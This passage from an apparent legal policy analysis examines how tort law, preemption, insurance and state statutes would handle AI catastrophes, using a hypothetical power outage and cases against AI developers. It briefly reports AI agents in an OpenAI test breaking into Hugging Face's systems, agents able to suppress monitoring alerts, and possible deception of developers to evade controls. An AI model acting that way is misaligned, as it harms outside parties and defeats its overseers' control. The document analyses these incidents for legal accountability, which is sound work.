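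A negligence claim does not depend on an AI law, so the task force has no obvious way to challenge such a claim. AB 316 is a more likely target because the legislature wrote it specifically for AI. If a federal court struck it down, a claimant could still sue, but the developer could again argue that its AI agent acted independently.

The White House's framework of 20 March 2026 bears more directly on tort law. It recommends that Congress stop states from regulating AI development or penalising developers when someone else uses their models unlawfully. States could still enforce generally applicable laws against developers, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *The White House's National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These two recommendations conflict when a third party misuses a model. Negligence law is generally applicable, but a verdict against a developer for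 harm done by a criminal who used its model might count as penalising the developer for the criminal's conduct.

Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) describes the framework as protection from lawsuits, while Alston & Bird considers its reach unclear. If Congress adopted the broader interpretation, the families suing over the Tumbler Ridge shooting could lose their claims. Hugging Face would not be affected, because no outsider misused the agents that broke into its systems.

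The FRONTIER Act is the leading bill on catastrophic risk. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office identifies SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois as the targets. It describes the bill as preserving generally applicable laws but does not mention tort.

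Because of that omission, a developer found negligent for never hiring an outside auditor could argue that the verdict imposes a new obligation about audits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on additional state "requirements" for approved medical devices also barred tort claims. But the boat-safety statute in *Sprietsma* banned only a state "law or regulation", and the Court held that those words did not cover common-law claims. The word "obligations" is closer to "requirements" than to "law or regulation".

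The exception for general laws should save most negligence claims, but courts sometimes find claims preempted despite such exceptions. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver claimed that her car should have had an airbag. Although the federal safety statute expressly preserved common-law liability, the Supreme Court rejected her claim five to four because regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several restraints. If a federal agency let AI developers choose among several ways to contain a test, a developer sued for not using one of them could argue that the claim was preempted for the same reason.

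One part of the bill plainly changes tort law. The largest developers would have to hire licensed private auditors, which the bill calls independent verification organisations. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), nobody could sue a licensed auditor over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct. The claimant would need clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard than the usual one in civil cases. If an auditor had carelessly approved the developer's safeguards in the power-outage example, neither the injured patient nor the owners of the idle factories could recover damages from the auditor.

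The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Trahan's summary describes this as the only way for "any federal actor" to restrict a model on that ground. A developer might argue that a federal judge is a federal actor and so cannot grant an injunction based on such a risk. That argument would fail in state court, which gives claimants another reason to sue there.

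The bill will probably change before Congress votes on it. Democrats won both houses in November, and Trahan is revising the bill so that it overrides only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. Even some defenders of state power would leave catastrophic risk to the federal government. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that the National Governors Association wants federal oversight of national and international risks and state control over how people use AI. That division makes sense for regulation, but applying it to liability would leave victims of the largest accidents without a claim unless Congress created one.

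### Section 230 and other people's words

Section 230 forbids courts to treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user defames a neighbour on a social network, the neighbour can sue the user but not the network. The protection does not apply if the service is responsible, even "in part", for creating or developing the information.

A language model composes its answers, so its developer appears to be at least a partial creator of them. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court denied Section 230 protection to a website that required users to state their sex and sexual orientation, because the website had helped to develop the allegedly discriminatory content. A chatbot contributes far more to its answers than that website did to its users' profiles. At oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), Justice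 Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not protect AI-generated text, though the Supreme Court decided the case without interpreting the statute.

A developer could reply that the user supplied the prompt and that other people wrote the training data. It could cite *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), in which Section 230 protected Google from liability for an automated search excerpt that seemed to connect a man with a sex crime. That precedent would help if a chatbot had only quoted a web page, but it is a weak basis for protecting new sentences that nobody else wrote.

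The Tumbler Ridge claims raise a different issue because the shooter wrote her own messages, which are clearly content from someone other than OpenAI. But the families complain partly that OpenAI failed to warn the police about those messages. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), a woman sued a modelling website that allegedly knew two men were using it to find rape victims. The federal appeals court that covers California let her claim proceed because the site could have warned her without removing or changing anything its users had posted.

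The White House's proposed protection would reach further than Section 230. Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* contrasts Section 230, which concerns other people's content, with the proposal's limit on penalties for other people's unlawful conduct. A developer could use that limit to defend a suit over a customer's cyberattack, even if the attack involved no publication.

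### Speech, tools and actions

The First Amendment limits tort law because an award of damages can suppress speech as effectively as a ban. It also protects people who want to receive speech, which is why the judge in *Garcia* let the chatbot's maker rely on its users' rights. A developer that defends an answer as its own protected speech would have difficulty also claiming immunity under Section 230, which covers only content provided by someone else.

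Older cases about books help show what the First Amendment might protect. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the publisher was not liable for the book's errors. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them much like a compass. It thought software that fails to produce the intended result might also be a product. A chatbot's essay on mushrooms resembles the encyclopedia, while a model that guides a surgical robot is closer to the charts.

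Instructions for a weapon are harder to classify. In *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), the publisher of a manual for contract killers conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it intended to help criminals. The appeals court held that the First Amendment did not bar a lawsuit by the families of three murder victims. AI developers do not intend to help terrorists, so they could argue that *Rice* does not apply to them. Their duty to restrict dangerous answers might then depend on whether a judge regards a model that designs a pathogen for one user as a publisher or a tool.

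Open-weight developers can also argue that publishing a model's weights is speech, because it means publishing a file. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court held that computer code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order addressed what the program did rather than what it expressed. A court could apply the same reasoning to weights that let anyone carry out a cyberattack.

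These difficulties mostly do not arise when an agent acts on other people's computers. California and LASST are suing over how OpenAI ran a test, not over what it published or what its agents told the public, so Section 230 does not help OpenAI. The First Amendment does not protect the agents' commands just because they were sent as text, since a human hacker also sends commands as text and has no constitutional right to break into a server. The electricity company in the power-outage example would have the same answers to both defences. The First Amendment also does not stop claimants from using the executives' public warnings as evidence, because a court can consider what defendants said without punishing them for saying it.

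A remedy can raise a free-speech problem even when the wrong it addresses does not. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Supreme Court let New York close a bookshop as a nuisance because customers were using it for prostitution. The closure stopped the sale of books, but the reason for it was unrelated to books. An order to isolate OpenAI's hacking tests is even easier to defend, because OpenAI could keep selling all its current models. The nonprofits' proposed freeze would stop five companies from releasing more capable models, including those that improved only at writing or translation. The companies would argue that the freeze restricts far more speech than necessary to prevent a cyberattack, and they would have a reasonable chance of persuading a judge.

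## Collecting when the loss exceeds the defendant's assets

A claimant who wins despite these defences may still go largely unpaid. If a court held the developer in the power-outage example strictly liable for all $30 billion, the developer's $10 billion in assets would cover only a third of it. American bankruptcy law generally gives tort claims no priority over other unsecured debts, so the injured patients would share the money with the idle factories. The patients and the owners of damaged property would collect about $1.3 billion of their $4 billion. Under ordinary negligence law, which excludes most of the factories' claims, they could have collected the full $4 billion.

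Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it cannot pay what a court would award. Being judgment-proof also weakens its incentive to prevent an accident. Because the developer can lose at most $10 billion, the $20 million precaution saves it only $8 million a year on average. A developer interested only in money therefore skips the precaution, and making it liable for larger sums does not change that decision.

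Weil wrote in Noema that once an award would bankrupt a company, it has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm gets. In a 2024 AXRP podcast interview, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he called such harms "practically non-compensable". They include human extinction and any disaster that would stop the courts from working.

### What developers could pay

The largest real developers are much richer than the hypothetical one. Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments on 30 June 2026, according to its offering document as quoted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (thezvi). In November it raised another $107.3 billion from its IPO and a private share sale (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation*, 2026). A company that rich could pay for the whole power outage several times over, and it would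 have good reason to buy the precaution.

The $1.5 trillion valuation is a poor guide to what victims could collect, because the shares would probably collapse after a catastrophe. Anthropic also owes about $450 billion under cloud-computing agreements over the next seven to ten years, most of which it cannot cancel, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. If Anthropic went bankrupt, the cloud companies could claim alongside the victims, although they would normally have to subtract whatever they earned from reselling the capacity.

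Anthropic warned investors that its "contractual protections and insurance may be insufficient", according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* reports that the company also said it might be unable to insure some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. These warnings need some discounting because investors can sue over a danger that a company left out, which gives its lawyers a strong reason to include it. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Jay Ritter, an expert on stock-market listings, as saying that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. But the warning about obtaining insurance still carries some weight, since Anthropic presumably knows what insurers have offered it.

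Smaller AI companies can run out of money without any catastrophe. Character Technologies, the defendant in *Garcia*, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware in the autumn of 2026. Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* reports that the company listed assets and liabilities of $50 million to $100 million each and was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. The lawsuits were therefore only part of its trouble. It wants to use the bankruptcy to settle all claims against it together, including those of private claimants and state investigators. Disney has offered $20 million for a permanent licence to the company's technology, and the company said it would keep operating while it looked for a buyer, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

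Bankruptcy normally halts private lawsuits, and a buyer can often take over a business free of old claims. If Character.AI went bankrupt, its chatbots could continue under a new owner while the people they allegedly harmed shared whatever the sale raised. The claimants' best protection is a solvent co-defendant, such as Google in *Garcia*. In *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a bankruptcy plan cannot release victims' claims against people or companies that are not bankrupt unless the victims consent. Claimants would be worse off if a frontier developer ran its most dangerous tests through a subsidiary with few assets, because a parent company is usually not liable for its subsidiary's debts.

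### Charging for the disaster that did not happen

Weil argues that if nobody can collect after the worst accidents, courts should add punitive damages to the compensation for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. The punitive damages would be proportional to the uninsurable risk that the developer took. Suppose an escaped agent does $50 million of damage, and there was a 1% chance that the same failure would have cost $100 billion. The developer would pay $50 million in compensation and $1 billion in punitive damages (1% of $100 billion). In a hundred such failures, about one would be the $100 billion catastrophe, and the punitive damages from the other 99 would roughly equal the damages that nobody could collect for it.

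In principle, this would correct the incentive in the power-outage example. Suppose that the developer's agents escape once in ten years on average and that one escape in 100 causes the outage, so the yearly chance of an outage is still 1 in 1,000. The developer cannot pay $20 billion of the loss, so each small escape would carry punitive damages of about $200 million (1% of $20 billion). If the precaution prevents four fifths of all escapes, it saves the developer $16 million a year in punitive damages on top of the $8 million it already saves. The total of $24 million equals the precaution's value to society, and the developer would now pay the $20 million for it.

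There will usually be several plaintiffs, and Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for each one's share:

*S* = *N* × (*C*<sub>P</sub> / *C*<sub>T</sub>) × (*E*<sub>P</sub> / *E*<sub>A</sub>)

*N* is the uninsurable harm that the developer should have expected when it trained or released the model. *C*<sub>P</sub> / *C*<sub>T</sub> is the plaintiff's share of all the harm that courts can compensate. The *E* terms measure how much preventing an injury would also have helped prevent the catastrophe, the first for this plaintiff's injury and the second for the average injury. If *N* is $1 billion, a plaintiff who suffered $10 million of the $50 million in compensable harm would start with a fifth of *N*, or $200 million. If precautions against her kind of injury would have been only half as effective as average at preventing the catastrophe,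 her share would fall to $100 million.

Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a drug trial and deceives or coerces patients into taking part, some of whom fall ill. If training and releasing the system had created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, the developer would owe a millionth of the damages that human extinction would warrant. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so the lives of the eight billion people alive today come to $80 quadrillion, and the developer would owe $80 billion even without counting future generations. Few companies could pay that, so for the most extreme risks Weil's remedy, like ordinary damages, is limited by the defendant's assets.

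### The constitutional ceiling

American courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, or something close to it. In California, the claimant needs clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and a company pays only if a senior person took part in the wrong, authorised it or approved it. Weil would drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, since a developer can create an uninsurable risk without being reckless.

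The Constitution also limits the size of punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), an insurer had refused to settle a claim over a fatal car crash for $50,000, the limit of its customer's policy, and then lost at trial. Utah's courts awarded the customer and his wife $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court reversed, saying that few punitive awards much above single-digit multiples of compensation would be constitutional, and that when compensation is substantial, an equal punitive award might be the most allowed. Utah's highest court then reduced the punitive damages to about $9 million. Weil's $1 billion is 20 times the $50 million of actual harm. A multiple of nine would allow $450 million, and a multiple of one would allow only $50 million.

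*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) severely limits the use of two earlier cases that seem to support large punitive awards for near misses. *State Farm* left an exception for especially bad conduct that causes little financial loss, and *TXO v. Alliance* (1993) upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of actual damage, partly because the defendant's scheme would have cost the victim millions had it worked. In *Philip Morris*, an Oregon jury had awarded a smoker's widow $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages. The Court held, five to four, that a jury may consider harm to other people when it judges how reprehensible the conduct was, but may not punish the defendant directly for that harm. It added that the potential harm it had considered in earlier cases was potential harm to the plaintiff.

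Nearly all the harm in Weil's calculation would have fallen on people outside the lawsuit. A plaintiff who stood to lose a tenth of the $100 billion might add 1% of that $10 billion, or $100 million, to her $50 million of actual harm, which would lower the ratio to about 7 to 1. Under *Williams*, the jury still could not set the award by adding up what everyone else might have lost. Making everyone at risk a plaintiff would not help in federal court, because under *TransUnion* people cannot recover damages there for a risk that never materialised.

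Weil told AXRP that judges would apply the constitutional limits and juries would work within them. Under those limits, his proposal can make a developer more cautious but will rarely make it pay for the whole risk. A statutory penalty paid to the state would avoid the rule about strangers but would face its own constitutional limits.

### Unknown odds and missing warnings

Expert estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ by factors of thousands, so it is hard to see how a jury could choose a number. Weil replies that the jury would only have to judge how risky this developer should have considered this system when deciding to train or release it. Safety researchers could estimate whether the model was able to cause a particular disaster and, if so, how likely it was to do so. Adding up the risks of the disasters they examined would give a minimum for the total risk. Jurors would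 then choose a figure within the range of reasonable estimates. Weil points out that jurors already put a dollar value on pain, and that their errors matter little as long as they aren't consistently too high or too low, because a developer responds to the award it expects on average.

However, errors in such awards are biased downward. Judges cut the highest awards and bankruptcy makes them uncollectable, but nothing raises the lowest ones. If one jury awarded $100 million and another $1.9 billion, the average would be $1 billion. Capping each award at $450 million would reduce the average to $275 million. Weil's argument would be sound if courts could enforce whatever juries decided.

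A developer might also focus on preventing the small accidents that lead to lawsuits and neglect the rare disaster. The formula partly addresses this, because it divides a fixed total among the accidents that still happen. A developer that halved its small escapes without making the outage less likely would pay about twice as much for each remaining one. But if it prevented all the small ones, it would pay nothing, however dangerous its work remained. The terms for how closely one precaution bears on another are meant to concentrate the damages on the most relevant accidents, but they also give the experts more to disagree about.

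Weil concedes, in a post for the Institute for Law & AI, that liability has trouble with uninsurable risks if warning shots are unlikely. The break-in at Hugging Face shows that even a warning shot may not be enough. Hugging Face did not sue, and neither LASST nor California is asking for punitive damages. Even if Hugging Face had sued and proved $1 million in losses, punitive damages of nine times that amount would be trivial to OpenAI.

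### What insurers will cover

A developer's insurer might be able to pay when the developer cannot. Weil would have legislators require liability insurance for training and releasing advanced systems, with more coverage required for models with more dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College (2026). California forbids insurers to pay punitive damages, however, so insurance could not cover the punitive damages Weil proposes everywhere.

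At a fair price, a policy for the full $30 billion in the power-outage example would cost $30 million a year without the precaution and $6 million with it. Spending $20 million on the precaution would therefore save the developer $24 million in premiums. If the law required only $10 billion of coverage, the saving would be $8 million and the developer would again skip the precaution. Compulsory insurance therefore has to exceed the company's own assets to strengthen its incentive to take precautions. Weil believed in 2024 that the largest available policies covered around $10 billion. He would start with a low figure and let developers prove that they could buy more coverage.

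Insurers, however, are mostly moving toward excluding AI risks. Older business policies covered many AI accidents because they did not mention AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, published three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest excludes generative-AI claims for bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury from a general liability policy (Jergler 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that insurers had filed 2,369 generative-AI exclusions for such policies across 49 states by mid-2026. Filing an exclusion only allows an insurer to use it, and the same article describes the rollout so far as limited.

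Some exclusions would apply even to companies that never used AI. The insurer Berkley has an exclusion for any claim arising from the use or development of AI "by any person or entity", according to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*. If shareholders sued the electricity company's directors for leaving the company vulnerable to the developer's agent, a policy with that wording might not pay. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, has warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

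Leading cyber insurers, by contrast, now expressly cover security failures caused by AI. But Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* reports that a $5 million policy might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim, and that some insurers exclude a single AI failure that hits many customers at once. An executive at Aon, another broker, said the industry could absorb one loss of $400 million but not 10,000 related claims from one AI provider's mistake. Insurance spreads losses that happen at different times, and a catastrophe of this kind would lead thousands of policyholders to claim at once.

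### When insurance makes accidents rarer

An insured developer also has less reason to be careful because someone else pays, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers do enough to outweigh it. Insurers can fund safety research, inspect customers' work, make customers pay the first part of any loss, and charge careless customers more or refuse to cover them. In the power-outage example, the $24 million saving exists only if the insurer can check that the developer has taken the precaution. An insurer that charged everyone the same would compensate the victims without making the outage any less likely.

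Insurers have a mixed record of reducing risk. Trout cites some that enforced private safety codes, and others that underpriced risks to win business or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. He thinks insurance is most promising for catastrophic accidents that harm third parties, because neither the market nor ordinary liability does much to prevent those. Frontier AI could cause such accidents, and he adds that the industry is young, overconfident and racing for market share.

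Trout does not expect the insurance market to solve this by itself. His preferred law would require a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, but not routine claims, through one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual that the developers own together. With a single insurer, developers could not shop around for the least demanding inspector, and each would have a reason to watch the others. He would forbid a developer to use an insurer that it alone owned, since the money would never leave its corporate group. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so he has an interest in the subject, though he says his employer did not fund the article. The weakest part of the plan is pricing, because a specialised insurer would have no more experience of AI catastrophes than anyone else.

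### The nuclear bargain

American nuclear power has used a similar arrangement since 1957, when private insurers would cover only $60 million in damages per reactor. The Price-Anderson Act required reactor operators to buy the available private insurance and had the government provide further coverage beyond it. Congress later replaced most of the government's share with a charge on the whole industry, and in 2024 it extended the Act to 2065.

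| Layer | Who pays | Sum for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| First | Private insurers of the site | $500 million |
| Second | Every large reactor's operator, after the accident | About $158 million per reactor plus up to 5% for legal costs, nearly $16 billion in total |
| Above the cap | Nobody automatically, but Congress has promised to act | No fixed sum |

No operator has to pay more than about $25 million a year per reactor into the second layer, so collecting the full sum would take almost seven years. The policies cover anyone who may be liable, including suppliers. After a serious accident, operators may have to waive several defences, so victims need not prove negligence. In return, victims lose the right to collect anything above the cap. The Supreme Court upheld this exchange in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), partly because Congress had promised to deal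 with larger losses. Congress has not yet had to act on that promise, because the worst American accident so far, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost the insurers only about $71 million. Compensation after Japan's Fukushima disaster has totalled several times the American cap.

A $16 billion fund would pay just over half of the $30 billion in the power-outage example, compared with a third from the developer alone. If five frontier developers shared the cost equally, each would owe about $3.2 billion, which at least Anthropic could afford. But capping each developer's loss would weaken its incentive to be careful. A developer that could lose only $3.2 billion would value the precaution at about $2.6 million a year. The five together would value it at only $13 million, so even if they agreed to police one another, they would not have enough reason to spend the $20 million.

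The nuclear industry can tolerate such a weak incentive because a federal regulator licenses every reactor and can shut it down. AI developers have no such regulator. Copying the cap without the licensing would improve compensation for moderately large accidents but reduce developers' incentive to avoid enormous ones.

### Damage that accumulates slowly

Oil companies could pay any climate award that a court is likely to make soon, and they earn money while the damage accumulates. Cigarette makers likewise financed their $206 billion settlement from later sales. A climate fund can therefore grow with the losses, as it would under the new cost-recovery statutes. Even oil companies could not pay for all the damage, since Callahan and Mankin's estimate of the heat losses from Chevron's emissions is several times the company's market value. But the estimate covers three decades, so a court or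 legislature could collect part of the total each year and keep the company in business to pay the rest.

Damages from an AI catastrophe would come due all at once, quite possibly just after the developer had lost its customers, so a fund to cover them would have to be full beforehand. At $1 billion a year, saving the $20 billion that the hypothetical developer lacks would take twenty years, and frontier models change every few months. Charging the other developers afterwards, as the nuclear scheme does, avoids the wait but works only if they still have money, and a disaster at one laboratory could frighten investors away from all of them.

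## What legislators change when existing law falls short

Courts cannot order every frontier developer to pay into a compensation fund before anyone has suffered a loss, so creating such a fund requires a statute, as do several smaller changes. Legislators can change one rule of an ordinary lawsuit, impose duties on developers, create a new right to sue, or make companies pay for past conduct. They can also shield an industry from claims.

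### Changing one rule

The smallest change legislators can make is to remove one obstacle to a claim and leave its other requirements in place. California did this with AB 316, which bars developers from arguing in their defense that their AI caused the harm autonomously. Such a change is easy to draft and has little effect on other law, but it helps only claimants whom that obstacle would have blocked.

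The rule against recovering purely financial loss prevents most victims of the power outage from recovering their losses. Congress lifted that rule for oil spills in the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which followed the *Exxon Valdez* spill in Alaska. Under the Act, a fishing crew or a hotel can recover profits it lost because oil damaged property or natural resources belonging to someone else. A similar clause for AI would let the idle factories and shops claim their $26 billion in losses.

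By itself, however, this change would hurt the injured patients, who would have to share the developer's $10 billion with the businesses. Congress could avoid this by ranking the claims. If claims for death, injury and property damage were paid first, those claimants would collect their $4 billion in full, and the businesses would divide the remaining $6 billion, about 23 cents for each dollar lost. A state could not easily do the same, because federal law sets the order of payment in bankruptcy.

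The European Commission tried to make causation easier to prove. Its AI Liability Directive, proposed in September 2022, would have applied to fault-based claims. A claimant would have had to show that the defendant broke a duty of care meant to prevent the damage, that the AI system's output (or failure to produce one) caused the damage, and that the breach had probably influenced the output or failure. The court would then have presumed that the breach caused the output or failure, unless the defendant disproved it. The directive would also have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems.

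The presumption would have helped plaintiffs mainly where nobody knew how likely the missing precaution was to have prevented the accident. If experts agreed that the precaution would have stopped only 40% of such accidents, the developer could have used that figure to rebut the presumption.

In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive, citing "no foreseeable agreement", and it formally did so that October. Many governments and companies thought the new Product Liability Directive made a second law unnecessary. Critics noted that the announcement came in the same week that the American vice-president, JD Vance, spoke in Paris against heavy regulation of AI. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, treats both directives as recognition that people harmed by AI are at a disadvantage in proving their cases. The Product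 Liability Directive covers only individuals, so the withdrawal matters most to businesses. A factory seeking compensation for an AI accident must rely on the ordinary fault rules of whichever member state's law applies.

### Duties for the largest developers

At first, the California and New York legislatures tried to regulate how safe a frontier model must be. California's SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the ban, and she signed them on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier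 AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley.

The laws enacted by California, New York and Illinois mostly impose duties to publish and report. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls California's SB 53 the first frontier AI safety legislation in the country, and the other two states copied much of its wording. In all three states, the heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which have trained a frontier model and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must comply with it. It must also publish a report with each new model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally.

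| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Time to report a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
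| Who can seek the penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Can a victim sue under it? | No | No | No |

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) gives the effective date of New York's law, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the Illinois penalties and dates. New York also makes large developers file a statement of who owns them and pay a share of the regulator's costs. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, notes that the Illinois and New York acts expressly rule out private suits. California, however, lets employees responsible for managing catastrophic risks sue if their employer punishes them for reporting a danger.

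A victim may still be able to use these statutes in a negligence case, because violating a safety statute can create a presumption of negligence in California. Suppose the developer in the power-outage example had promised the $20 million precaution in its published framework. Failing to take the precaution would then have violated SB 53, and an injured patient could ask the court to presume negligence. Without SB 53, the same broken promise would only be a departure from company policy, which is weaker evidence. According to the text in AGORA, SB 53's duties add to those under other law and do not limit existing remedies. The New York State Legislature included almost the same clause in RAISE, but also preserved a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible.

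Developers can protect themselves by promising less in their frameworks. All three states list the subjects that a framework must cover, such as the security of unreleased models and the risks of internal use, but they don't set an acceptable level of risk. A company that writes "we apply safeguards appropriate to the risk" gives a future claimant very little to rely on. The company may also have failed to describe its approach properly, but an attorney general would have to pursue that failure.

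The penalties are too small to change this calculation. The hypothetical developer saves $20 million a year by skipping the precaution. If each state treated that as one violation, the three states could together fine it at most $3 million the first time and $7 million each time after that. But a judge could impose far more by counting every test run as a separate violation, and bad publicity would presumably concern OpenAI or Anthropic more than the fine.

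The reporting duties also have a gap. Under all three statutes, losing control of a model is a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the Hugging Face break-in injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion. It could otherwise qualify only if July's agents deceived their developer to get around controls, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Whether they did is debatable. The agents that OpenAI described in October, which could suppress monitoring alerts during internal use, come closer. The best-documented escape may therefore not have been reportable under statutes written for such dangers. Legislators could fix this by expanding the definition to include any unauthorised entry into an outsider's computers.

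*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies the annual audit as the significant advance in Illinois. Under the Illinois *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, assesses the developer's internal controls and lists material departures from the statute's requirements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

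A list of departures signed by an independent auditor would give a claimant excellent evidence of breach. The audit would also weaken the developer's incentive not to look for problems, because someone else would be looking. But the auditor checks whether the developer did what its framework and the statute require, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

### A new right to sue

None of these acts gives victims a claim of their own. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025, would do so for the whole country. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for:

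- failing to take reasonable care in design;
- failing to give adequate warnings;
- breaking an express promise about the product;
- supplying a product in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition.

A company that deploys someone else's system could also be liable if it substantially modified or deliberately misused the system. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue. Developers could not use their terms of service to make customers give up these rights, and foreign developers would have to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers. States could keep or enact stronger protections.

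The bill would settle whether software is a product, a question on which American courts have divided. It would also give victims in every state the same minimum rights, which partly resolves the developers' complaint about inconsistent state law. The requirement for foreign companies to appoint an agent addresses a problem Tran emphasises. The people harmed, the developer and the company that builds on its model may all be in different countries, and it is often unclear whose courts and law apply.

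But the bill would add less for catastrophes than its title suggests. Its sponsors introduced it soon after parents of teenagers who had died or harmed themselves testified to the Senate about chatbots, and it fits those cases best. A claimant alleging defective design would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative existed, which is hard for behaviour that nobody knows how to prevent. To cover an escape like July's, a drafter would need to state explicitly that a developer is liable for a model it is only testing.

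Congress has not passed the bill. It went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Someone would then have to reintroduce it without Durbin, who is retiring.

### Charging for past conduct

In 2024, Vermont and New York passed "climate superfund" acts that charge fossil-fuel producers for the cost of adapting to a warmer climate. The states do not have to prove that anyone was careless. The acts are named after the federal Superfund law of 1980, which makes companies pay to clean up toxic sites, in many cases for dumping that was lawful at the time.

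The acts apply to companies responsible for more than a billion tonnes of greenhouse gases over a period that starts in 1995 in Vermont and in 2000 in New York. Officials convert each company's coal, oil and gas into tonnes of carbon dioxide with standard factors. In New York, the bill is then

*P* = $75 billion × (*E*<sub>C</sub> / *E*<sub>T</sub>)

where *E*<sub>C</sub> is the company's emissions and *E*<sub>T</sub> is the total for all the companies covered. A producer with 5% of that total would owe $3.75 billion, or $150 million a year if it paid over 25 years. Vermont has no fixed total. Its treasurer has to work out what the emissions have cost the state, and each company pays in proportion to its share.

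The formula avoids almost all the questions that defeated climate claimants in court, such as whether a flood can be traced to a refinery and how much oil a careful company would have sold. But it also has the defects that opponents emphasise.

One objection to the climate acts is that they are retroactive, since the companies sold the fuel legally years before the acts existed. In *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn* (1976), the Supreme Court let Congress make coal companies pay benefits to sick miners who had left the industry before the law passed. In *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), however, it struck down a charge for retired miners' health care, as applied to a company that had left coal mining in 1965. The majority could not agree on a single reason, but the size of the charge and how far back it reached were important. The climate acts fall between the two cases, because the companies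 are still in business and have known about warming for decades, but the sums are very large.

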